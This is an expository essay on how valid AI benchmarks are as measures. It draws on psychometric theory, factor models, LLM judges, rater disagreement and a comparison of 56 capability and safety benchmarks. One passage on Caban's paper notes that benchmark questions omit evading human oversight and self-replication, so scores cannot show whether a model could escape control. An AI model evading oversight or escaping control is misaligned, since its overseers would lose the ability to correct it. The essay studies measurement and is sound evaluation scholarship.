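Lee's comparison also shows that a model can lead on a general index but trail on a specific skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. A company choosing a programming assistant would have done better to use the second ranking. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and say they used one to see whether the simplest approach would be informative.

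The distances between models are less certain than their order because, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, they depend on the shape of the assumed curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula makes the step from 27% to 50% as large as the step from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and space the models differently. If every benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would give only the models' order. This adds to Michell's objection to fitted models. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, since the scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks.

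He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new generation of tests covered a narrower range of ability than the last, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress slowed. The statistical model can distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that all benchmarks have the same curve shape.

### What a common factor shows

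A large common factor shows that models which do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, but not why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores captures about half of the variation between models, and contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Similarly, hotels with comfortable beds often serve good breakfasts because they spend money on both, not because both depend on a single skill.

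The same analysis found a second, much smaller pattern, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs with little supervision, but its models had not become exceptional at maths as a result. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

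Anyone who uses scores for prediction needs to know which world we are in. In a deep world, a high score is a good sign even for a task no developer has thought of, while in a contingent world it is a good sign only for the kinds of task developers have worked on. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates the general point with a legal example. A model that passes a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied. Both descriptions fit every answer on the test, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current law. Testing the model on more questions of the same kind would not settle which description is right.

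Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks from the organisation's daily business, with an average of 65%. Both were near the top of the index, so their rank there matched their rank on these tasks quite well. But nobody could have learned from the index alone whether 166 points is enough to do the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even these two newer models, which then topped the index, fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

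### Is the common factor just size?

Language models, unlike people, have a known size, the number of parameters adjusted in training, and larger models usually do better. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that the general ability found in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. Kearns used the results of 4,395 models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

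An ordinary factor model of these results produced one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, though nobody had told the factor model how large they were. Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, with two changes. It lets size influence the latent capabilities, and it replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing:

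P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

Here c is the chance of guessing right, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a four-option question gets it right 62.5% of the time. The new statistical model has three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single general factor.

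Kearns's own results suggest instead that the curve broke up the dominant factor and that size had little to do with it. When he fitted a version with the curve but without any information about size, he found almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also can't fully explain the agreement between tasks. Their average rank correlation was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicted.

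This is awkward for anyone who hopes to let the data define the constructs, because whether these 4,395 models had one main capability or three depended on the shape of a curve that the researcher had to choose. Kearns had a good reason for his choice, since earlier work had found that such curves predict benchmark scores better than straight lines.

Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each task in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for an existing method that also extracts capabilities from scores, and 3.56 for size alone. His model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and a single task accounted for about 70% of the average lead. The experiment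 gives good reason to prefer extracted capabilities to size as a predictor, but little reason to prefer either extraction method.

### Why a name still needs an argument

A factor is a column of weights, and a person has to decide what to call it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an older benchmark with a section meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by how models performed on them, items with the same answer mostly ended up together. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Apparently, the models differed partly in which animal they tended to name. Someone who knew the section was meant to test deduction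 and saw only the weights might have mistaken the groups for different kinds of deduction.

The same researchers found four factors in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many academic subjects. They gave GPT-5 the 100 items most closely tied to each factor, asked it to label the factor, and revised the labels by hand. They labelled one factor "formal, quantitative, multi-step modeling" and predicted that scores on its items would correlate with scores on two outside benchmarks of scientific and mathematical reasoning. The results broadly matched this prediction. Two factors labelled as recall and conceptual understanding were less closely related to those benchmarks, as one would expect. The researchers treat this as descriptive evidence for the labels and don't claim that it is conclusive.

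This is a sensible way to justify a name, but it still depends on a definition. Anyone who predicts that a factor called quantitative reasoning will correlate more with one benchmark than with another must already have some idea of what quantitative reasoning is.

### Why capabilities suit this approach better than harms

Item response and factor models assume that constructs are reflective, meaning they cause their indicators, as a fever does. Constructs that consist of their indicators are called formative. A well-known example is the Apgar score, which the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar devised in 1952. A midwife or doctor gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour) and adds up the points.

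A shortage of oxygen can affect all five signs, so they often go together, but the score doesn't depend on that. If heart rate varied independently of the other signs, a factor model would give it little weight. A statistician might then drop it from the test as a poor indicator, but a doctor would keep it, because a baby with a failing heart is in danger whatever its colour. Each sign belongs in the score because it matters to the baby's survival, which correlations among the signs can't establish.

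The safety of a chatbot looks more like the condition of a newborn than like skill at algebra. A chatbot might never use a slur and still reveal private data or explain how to make a poison. A 2026 study of 56 benchmarks bears on whether such failures go together. But even if leaks of private data were unrelated to the other failures, that would not justify leaving them out of a safety score. Kearns notes that his tasks do not assess safety, where he thinks understanding a model's gaps is more urgent.

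Serious harms may also be rare, and rare events give these statistical models little information. Epoch AI includes an AI model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are little help in telling which model is better. A chatbot that demeans somebody in 9 of 1,000 replies has a rate of 0.9%. A capability score that low would be a sign that the test was too hard, but the difference between harm rates of 0.9% and 0.1% may be the most important thing to find out.

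Prediction is also harder to use as a test for fairness scores. If a coding score is meant to predict whether programs will run, people can run them to check, but someone must decide which outcome a fairness score should predict before anyone can test it. The hospitals' model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined might have passed any test of how well it predicted cost. Only people with a different idea of what the model should measure could see the problem. A council that chose the chatbot with the fewest complaints would run a similar risk, since residents who miss out on a benefit because of bad advice may never learn that they were entitled to it.

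## How a measure can be checked when there is no true value to compare it with

Machine learning researchers usually check a classifier by running it on examples that people have already labelled and counting its mistakes. This works if the labels are right. But Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. If a bias test's results don't match its labels, either could be wrong.

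Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychologist who wants to know whether people who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and who compares the dot-counting with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist says the man was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so there is no good reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the truth and judge the dot-counting by it.

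One response is to set aside the trait, such as rigidity, and ask only what the test predicts. In 1950 the psychologist Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond the outcome it predicts. This is close to the view that an AI score can be useful without a defined construct. Cronbach and Meehl reply that people who use tests often need predictions about situations nobody has studied. A counsellor who knows only that a test predicts sweaty palms before an exam would need some idea of what it measures to use it to predict how a client will cope with a new job.

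### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl propose checking whether a test behaves as a measure of the construct should. In their main example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, it should also correlate with other signs of anxiety. It correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair their thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If it measured ambition, it should be related to the students' career aims and values, but it is barely related to either.

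Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. No single observation in the network serves as the true value. The network can even lead researchers to trust a measure over the standard they first checked it against. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's schoolwork.

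When a prediction fails, there are three possible explanations. Suppose a company predicts that the chatbots with the worst rudeness scores will receive the most complaints, and finds no relation. The test may not measure rudeness. The theory may be wrong, perhaps because people rarely bother to complain about a rude chatbot. Or the study may have been too small. Cronbach and Meehl let the test's developer pursue any of these explanations, but anyone who revises the theory must test the new version on new data. A developer who keeps blaming the theory without testing the revisions is heading for "delusion". Users of a published test should be stricter, and treat negative evidence as a reason to stop using it until someone has resolved the problem.

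These checks estimate the degree to which a test measures a construct. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, this suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36% of the variation. The share due to creativity then seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

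This method works poorly when the theory behind it is vague, because a vague theory makes few predictions that could fail. Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations". Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed their advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. The theory available to AI evaluators is even less developed. They can say that a biased chatbot should probably show its bias in more than one language, but not how strong the bias should be in each.

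### Valid for what?

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of what people conclude from scores and do with them, not of the test itself. For example, a pupil who knows the maths but reads English badly gets a low score on a maths test with long, complicated questions. The score may be a fair guide to how the pupil would do in a course taught from an English textbook, but it is a misleading measure of mathematical knowledge.

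Messick names two main threats to validity, and says that both are present in every assessment. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may depend on something else as well, which can make the test too hard, as in the maths example, or too easy. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example of a test that was too easy, a benchmark for AI agents in which programs that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. The paper also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions. Of the questions' coverage of capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. Because the questions leave out those capabilities, even a high score on them doesn't show whether a model could escape control.

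Messick also wants evaluators to consider what happens when people use the scores. He counts harm against validity only when it arises because the test left out part of what it was meant to measure or picked up something irrelevant. If a test correctly shows that one school's pupils know less chemistry, and the school suffers as a result, the harm is a problem for social policy and doesn't make the test less valid.

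### Seven kinds of evidence

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity that evaluators can examine and apply each to their count of phrases that demean certain social groups.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | What would count against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that it ignores common slurs |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and combine them correctly? | An audit finds that a bug leaves one kind of phrase out of the total |
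| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same or similar concepts? | A classifier trained to find the same phrases gives very different counts |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores are nearly identical to those from a measure of negative sentiment |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things outside the measure? | The scores don't help to identify which users had mentioned one of the groups |
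| Hypothesis | Do the scores confirm what people already know about the concept? | Demeaning text is known to cause many complaints, but high scores don't go with complaints |
| Consequential | What happens because people measure this way? | Developers use the scores to block text, and the chatbot stops helping disabled people write about their lives |

Face validity is the weakest of these checks. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who assess doctors and nurses, compares relying on it to judging a car's speed by its colour, and discourages the term. Still, asking a colleague to look at a measure takes very little effort, and they may spot the missing slurs.

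Convergent evidence, which is agreement with another measure of the same construct, is stronger, but it assumes that somebody has already validated the other measure. Two classifiers trained on labels from the same careless annotators will agree with each other and share the annotators' mistakes. Disagreement is also hard to interpret if the two measures use different definitions, because it may come from the definitions or from how people applied them.

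Interpreting discriminant evidence also takes some judgement. Text that demeans people is often hostile, so a good measure of demeaning text should correlate somewhat with a measure of hostility, and no correlation would be as suspicious as a perfect one. A measure fails most clearly when its scores vary with something that should be irrelevant. Wallach and colleagues mention a finding that scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning were related to how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data.

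A program could easily pass the predictive test in the table without measuring insults. If it only counted the words "women" and "disabled" in the replies, it would still do well at identifying users who had mentioned those groups. Comparing its counts with a measure of how often replies mention the groups would reveal the problem. Messick therefore requires both convergent and discriminant evidence, but no other particular kind, as long as the whole case is convincing.

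Messick also rejects consequential validity as a separate type of validity, because he regards consequences as part of the evidence about what scores mean. Wallach and colleagues give it its own heading and include harms that Messick would probably classify differently, such as distress among annotators who spend weeks reading insults. An evaluator should care about that distress even though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

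### How a second indicator exposed an error

A 2019 study of American hospitals by Obermeyer and colleagues is a well-known example of what such checks can find. The hospitals chose patients for a programme of extra care using a model that predicted each patient's future medical costs. The model looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to cost about the same.

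Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with a different indicator of need, the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, so a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would raise Black patients' share of the group selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

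The number of chronic illnesses isn't the true value of medical need either. It depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of them. But this would tend to hide illness among patients with poor access to care, making the gap look smaller than it was. The researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure, which depend less on how doctors keep records, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. These indicators were imperfect in different ways but supported the same conclusion, much as different kinds of thermometer once converged on the freezing point of mercury.

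This is the kind of harm Messick had in mind. Patients missed out on care because the score depended on access to doctors as well as on illness.

### A chain of inferences

Lists of validity evidence don't show an evaluator where to begin. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complains that the official advice to gather plenty of evidence encourages people to gather whatever is easiest. He compares them to a pilot who is lost, with a broken compass, but tells the passengers they are making excellent time.

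Kane proposes writing down every step from the score to the decision, then testing the most doubtful steps. His example is an algebra test that a college uses to place new students in calculus or a remedial algebra course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right parts of algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes, probably without noticing, that the remedial course works. Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, so it would be more useful to study the pass mark. If the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra in the first few weeks, the test may measure algebra accurately and still be useless for placing students.

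Kane later grouped the steps into four inferences, which Cook and Hatala explain. Suppose a bank reads that a chatbot scored 90% on a benchmark of maths problems, and wants to use the chatbot to check mortgage calculations.

The bank must first assume that the scoring recorded the chatbot's performance correctly. If the scoring program only accepts answers that match the key exactly, it may reject "one half" when the answer in the key is 0.5. The next inference, generalisation, extends the result from these questions to all the questions the benchmark could have included. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark built from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results don't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

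In the extrapolation step, the bank infers from the chatbot's results on test questions how it will do on real mortgages, where customers leave out figures or give the wrong ones. The last inference is from expected performance to a decision, and it can fail even if all the others hold. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives false alarms and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. Similarly, a chatbot that makes few mistakes could be a bad purchase if each mistake costs the bank a lot of money.

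Kane writes that such an argument is "no stronger than its weakest links". Caban suggests that it may be weaker than that, because losses multiply. If an evaluation of an AI agent loses 30% of the valid signal when someone generates the tasks, 20% when a language model plays the user, and 25% when a judge scores the result, then it keeps at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42,

or 42%. This is a useful warning, but Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb and not as a theorem. Nobody has a common unit for the signal lost at each stage, and in the five benchmark set-ups that Caban examined, the loss at the judging stage couldn't be estimated at all. It is easier to show that a single link is weak. In one study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the user.

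Evaluators could never finish checking every assumption, because each check brings in new ones. Kane accepts this and thinks evaluators should, like other scientists, take some things for granted until there is a reason to doubt them. A psychologist who measures reaction times doesn't first test the physics of the electronic timer. In AI evaluation, it is less clear which assumptions are well enough established to take for granted.

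### What the makers of benchmarks check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark developers gather this kind of evidence. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model filtered these, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of the remaining papers and assessed them.

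| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

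The first figure is better than critics of AI evaluation might expect, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks, for instance, are often meant to measure qualities such as harmlessness, which people define in different ways. The second figure also reflects a lenient standard. Some papers qualified because they used real tasks, and others because they suggested that their design captured what users want, which is a weak argument for validity.

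The low rate of statistical comparison is the hardest to excuse, since the calculation takes minutes. Suppose two models answer 500 questions each and get 82% and 80% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. A leaderboard would rank the 82% model first even though its lead is smaller than the difference that chance typically produces.

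The review's own measurements need checking too. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. The statistic they used is

κ = (agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means that the reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. For a question with four options, it means about 64%. Experts using a detailed list of questions thus often disagreed about what a paper had done. The percentages in the table are best read as rough estimates, although a gap as large as the one between 78% and 16% is unlikely to be due to the choice of reviewers.

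The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it can't show whether practice has improved since then. Caban's more recent survey covers 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, published between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 26 reported no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover the main ways evaluations fail, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole field. To check the coding, Caban had three language models classify the same papers, and the four raters largely agreed on which papers lacked such a statistic (0.834, where 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether each paper had handled agreement between raters properly. The share judged not to have done so ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%, depending on the rater.

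### When raters disagree for good reasons

Raters disagree partly because they get tired, skip a sentence or misunderstand the guidelines, and better training helps with all of these problems. But two careful raters can also follow the same guidelines and reach different, reasonable conclusions about the same reply. Cronbach and Meehl noted that such differences also affect whether people accept a test as valid. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people and another also includes hidden hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't.

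Evaluators usually settle disagreement by majority vote. Suppose ten annotators read 100 replies. They all agree that 10 replies are demeaning and 50 are harmless. On each of the other 40, four annotators say "demeaning" and six say "harmless", and both readings are defensible. By majority vote, 10% of the replies are demeaning. The average annotator calls 26% of them demeaning, and counting every reply that at least four annotators call demeaning gives 50%. All three figures come from the same votes, and nobody made a mistake.

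Which LLM judge looks best also depends on the choice between them. The table compares three judges that all get the 60 clear cases right and differ only on the disputed ones.

| | Replies it flags | Agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | The 10 clear cases | 100% |
| Judge B | The 10 clear cases and 16 disputed ones | 84% |
| Judge C | The 10 clear cases and all 40 disputed ones | 60% |

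A developer who validates judges against the majority vote will choose A. But B flags as many replies as the average annotator, who also agrees with the majority only 84% of the time. A public service that wants to find every reply that a sizeable minority would resent should choose C, which comes last in the table. Validating against the majority vote means treating the majority's answers to 40 open questions as facts and scoring the judges on how well they reproduce them.

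Keeping all the votes would be better. Evaluators can also ask annotators to mark every rating they consider reasonable, and count a judge as wrong only when it gives a rating that hardly any of them accept. By that standard, none of the three judges has made an error, so the developer has to choose among them by deciding what the score is for.

Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly on the wrong result. For example, if a language model plays the users and imitates speakers of a dialect badly, the judges may be unanimous about conversations that no real user would have.

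People who mark exams have long treated raters as fallible instruments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to test workers who use AI assistants, reports that frameworks for automated marking treat the computer as another rater and require evidence of its agreement, severity and fairness. One statistical model extends Rasch's by subtracting the rater's severity, as well as the task's difficulty, from the test-taker's ability. If a lenient rater has a 73% chance of passing a reply, a rater one unit more severe has a 50% chance of passing it.

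A uniformly severe judge does little harm when it marks every chatbot, because it lowers all their scores. Severity does more harm when it varies with the material. According to Caban, LLM judges are less accurate for some dialects than for others. A judge that is harsher on one dialect will penalise whichever chatbot has more users who speak it, and overall agreement may still be very high if those users are a small part of the sample.

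### Is validity about causes?

Denny Borsboom thinks that most of these theories answer the wrong question. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), he and two colleagues argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because rising temperature makes mercury expand. It was valid before anyone had a good theory of heat, so its validity can't consist in a network of evidence. On this account, Messick and Kane describe how people might come to believe that a test is valid, rather than what makes it valid.

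The objection is strong when a validation consists only of correlations. Taller people tend to be heavier, so a bathroom scale's readings rise with height and would fit into a network of predictions about height. The scale still doesn't measure height, because weight moves the needle. A network can also make good predictions while assuming things that don't exist. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well by assuming that the planets moved on circles attached to other circles.

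Defenders of the broader view can accept Borsboom's definition and reply that researchers cannot directly observe whether an attribute causes a score and must infer it, mostly from the kinds of evidence Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Besides correlations, these include experiments that change the attribute to see whether the score changes too, and studies of how people arrive at their answers. Such studies can show that pupils failed a maths test because they misread the questions. Messick thought that direct study of these processes might be the most illuminating evidence.

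The causal account also leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Scores on the college's algebra test may depend only on skill in algebra, and the pass mark may still be wrong. Borsboom can reasonably say that the pass mark is a question about a decision and not about measurement, but someone still needs to check it, because a wrong pass mark can put students in the wrong class.

The causal account fits social constructs badly when a concept consists of its signs instead of causing them. If "demeaning text" just means text that contains certain kinds of phrase, no hidden quantity of demeaningness produces the phrases. But an evaluator can still test whether the phrases produce the counts, by planting 50 of them in harmless replies. If the count rises by only 35, the instrument misses about 30% of such phrases. The number planted is a true value to compare with, but the comparison only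 shows how well the instrument follows the definition and can't show whether the definition is good.

Developers can check a bias test by deliberately making an AI system more prejudiced, which psychologists cannot ethically do to a person. For example, a developer can train a copy of a chatbot to be more contemptuous of older people and see whether its score on the test gets worse. The developer should also train another copy to be curt with everyone. If that copy's score gets worse by the same amount, the test is probably measuring general rudeness rather than prejudice.

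## Whether tests with the same name measure the same thing

A company that wants a chatbot with little bias can choose from at least half a dozen bias benchmarks. If they all measure the same thing, they should rank chatbots in roughly the same order, and the company can use whichever is cheapest. If they don't, the choice of benchmark may decide which chatbot appears least biased. AI evaluators can commit what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. They can also commit the jangle fallacy by assuming that tests with different names must measure different things.

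### Separating the construct from the method

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test's scores depend on both the construct it measures and the method it uses. For example, a chatbot's scores on a multiple-choice test of bias depend partly on its bias and partly on how well it handles multiple-choice questions. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlate every test with every other. The resulting table of correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

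The matrix below shows invented correlations between four tests across 100 chatbots. Two tests measure freedom from bias, and two measure caution, which here means refusing dangerous requests. For each construct, one test uses multiple-choice questions and the other uses free replies graded by an LLM judge. The numbers on the diagonal are each test's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Bias, multiple choice | Caution, multiple choice | Bias, judged replies | Caution, judged replies |
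|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, multiple choice | 0.90 | | | |
| Caution, multiple choice | 0.65 | 0.88 | | |
| Bias, judged replies | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | |
| Caution, judged replies | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The first is that tests of the same construct by different methods agree to a useful degree. Here they correlate at 0.35 for bias and 0.30 for caution, which is weak but probably not due to chance. The second is that these tests agree better than tests that share neither construct nor method, and they do, since the latter correlate at only 0.20 and 0.15. The third is that they also agree better than tests of different constructs that share a method. They fall far short of this, because the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.65 and the two judged tests at 0.60. The fourth is that the constructs are related in the same pattern whatever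 the method, which can be checked only with at least three constructs.

Someone who saw only the multiple-choice tests might conclude that unbiased chatbots are usually cautious too. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar real case, in which researchers used both interviews and a checklist to measure people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses. In the interviews, the two attitudes correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview and checklist measures of the attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10.

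A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of something else. Three parts of an American test of social intelligence correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. These results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

AI benchmarks don't come in sets that measure every concept by every method, and hardly anyone has validated them, so there is no trusted benchmark to compare the others with. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach by comparing whole groups of benchmarks. They collected 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and noted what each one's developers said it measured. They then sorted the benchmarks under 11 labels, such as reasoning, knowledge,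 bias and refusal, and ran 53 models on them. The open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

They dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, so the rankings contained little information. On the other four, the scores depended too much on the form of the answer. One of these was bAbI, the source of the items about wolves and sheep. The instructions called for a one-word answer, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a two-step route such as "west north". Models that followed the instructions got these items wrong, and 47 models got none of them right.

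Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the AI models. For the 37 benchmarks whose answers are marked right or wrong, they also analyzed individual answers. They fitted two versions of an item response model to each pair, one giving each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks and the other giving it a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, as measured by AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities predict the answers better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

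| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Benchmarks with the same safety label agreed much less than benchmarks with the same capability label, with an average rank correlation 0.29 lower. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative. Weak old models don't explain the gap, because it was larger among newer models (0.38) than among those released before October 2024 (0.21).

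The weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because a label such as bias may cover several things that need not go together. Some bias benchmarks reward opposite behaviour. One penalises a model whose decisions about loans or scholarships change with a person's race or gender. Another rewards a model for treating groups differently where that is appropriate. A model that always ignored group membership would do well on the first and badly on the second. Both may be good benchmarks, but a buyer who treats them as interchangeable measures of bias will misjudge models.

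The item-level results need similar care because they depend on the assumption that each benchmark measures a single ability. A safety benchmark can violate this assumption without being faulty if, like the Apgar score, it combines signs that matter for separate reasons. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a poor result as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is faulty.

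The capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Except for summarisation, benchmarks with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label. In the table, giving models separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark improved the predictions by 0.011, less than doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks. Kearns explains why agreement between benchmarks with the same label isn't enough. Models can solve mathematical problems, but if success on one mathematical benchmark predicts success on everything else equally well, the scores give no reason to credit models with a distinct mathematical ability.

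Reasoning and knowledge might still be distinct. A strong general ability raises all the correlations and can hide smaller differences between them, especially when the models vary widely in size. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor, but they suggest that later studies should. Until a study does, the result shows that a buyer can't use these scores to tell whether a model is better at reasoning in particular or better in general.

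### When the format matters more than the concept

Several of the bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, so Desai and colleagues could use them much as Campbell and Fiske would have. A model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark predicted its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark far better than its rank for gender bias on another. The average correlation was higher by 0.72. If the benchmarks measured gender bias as such, a model's rank for gender bias on one should predict its rank for gender bias on another.

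The researchers then compared the influence of the concept a benchmark is meant to measure with the influence of its scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by an LLM judge. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

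These figures probably overstate the effect of format. In this study, LLM judges graded only benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal, including all but one of the refusal benchmarks, so format and concept largely overlap. The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, whose developers also made a refusal test with free replies. It suggests that format still matters, because in the rankings it grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the judged tests of refusal. It also correlated at about 0.5 with questions from the admission test for American law schools.

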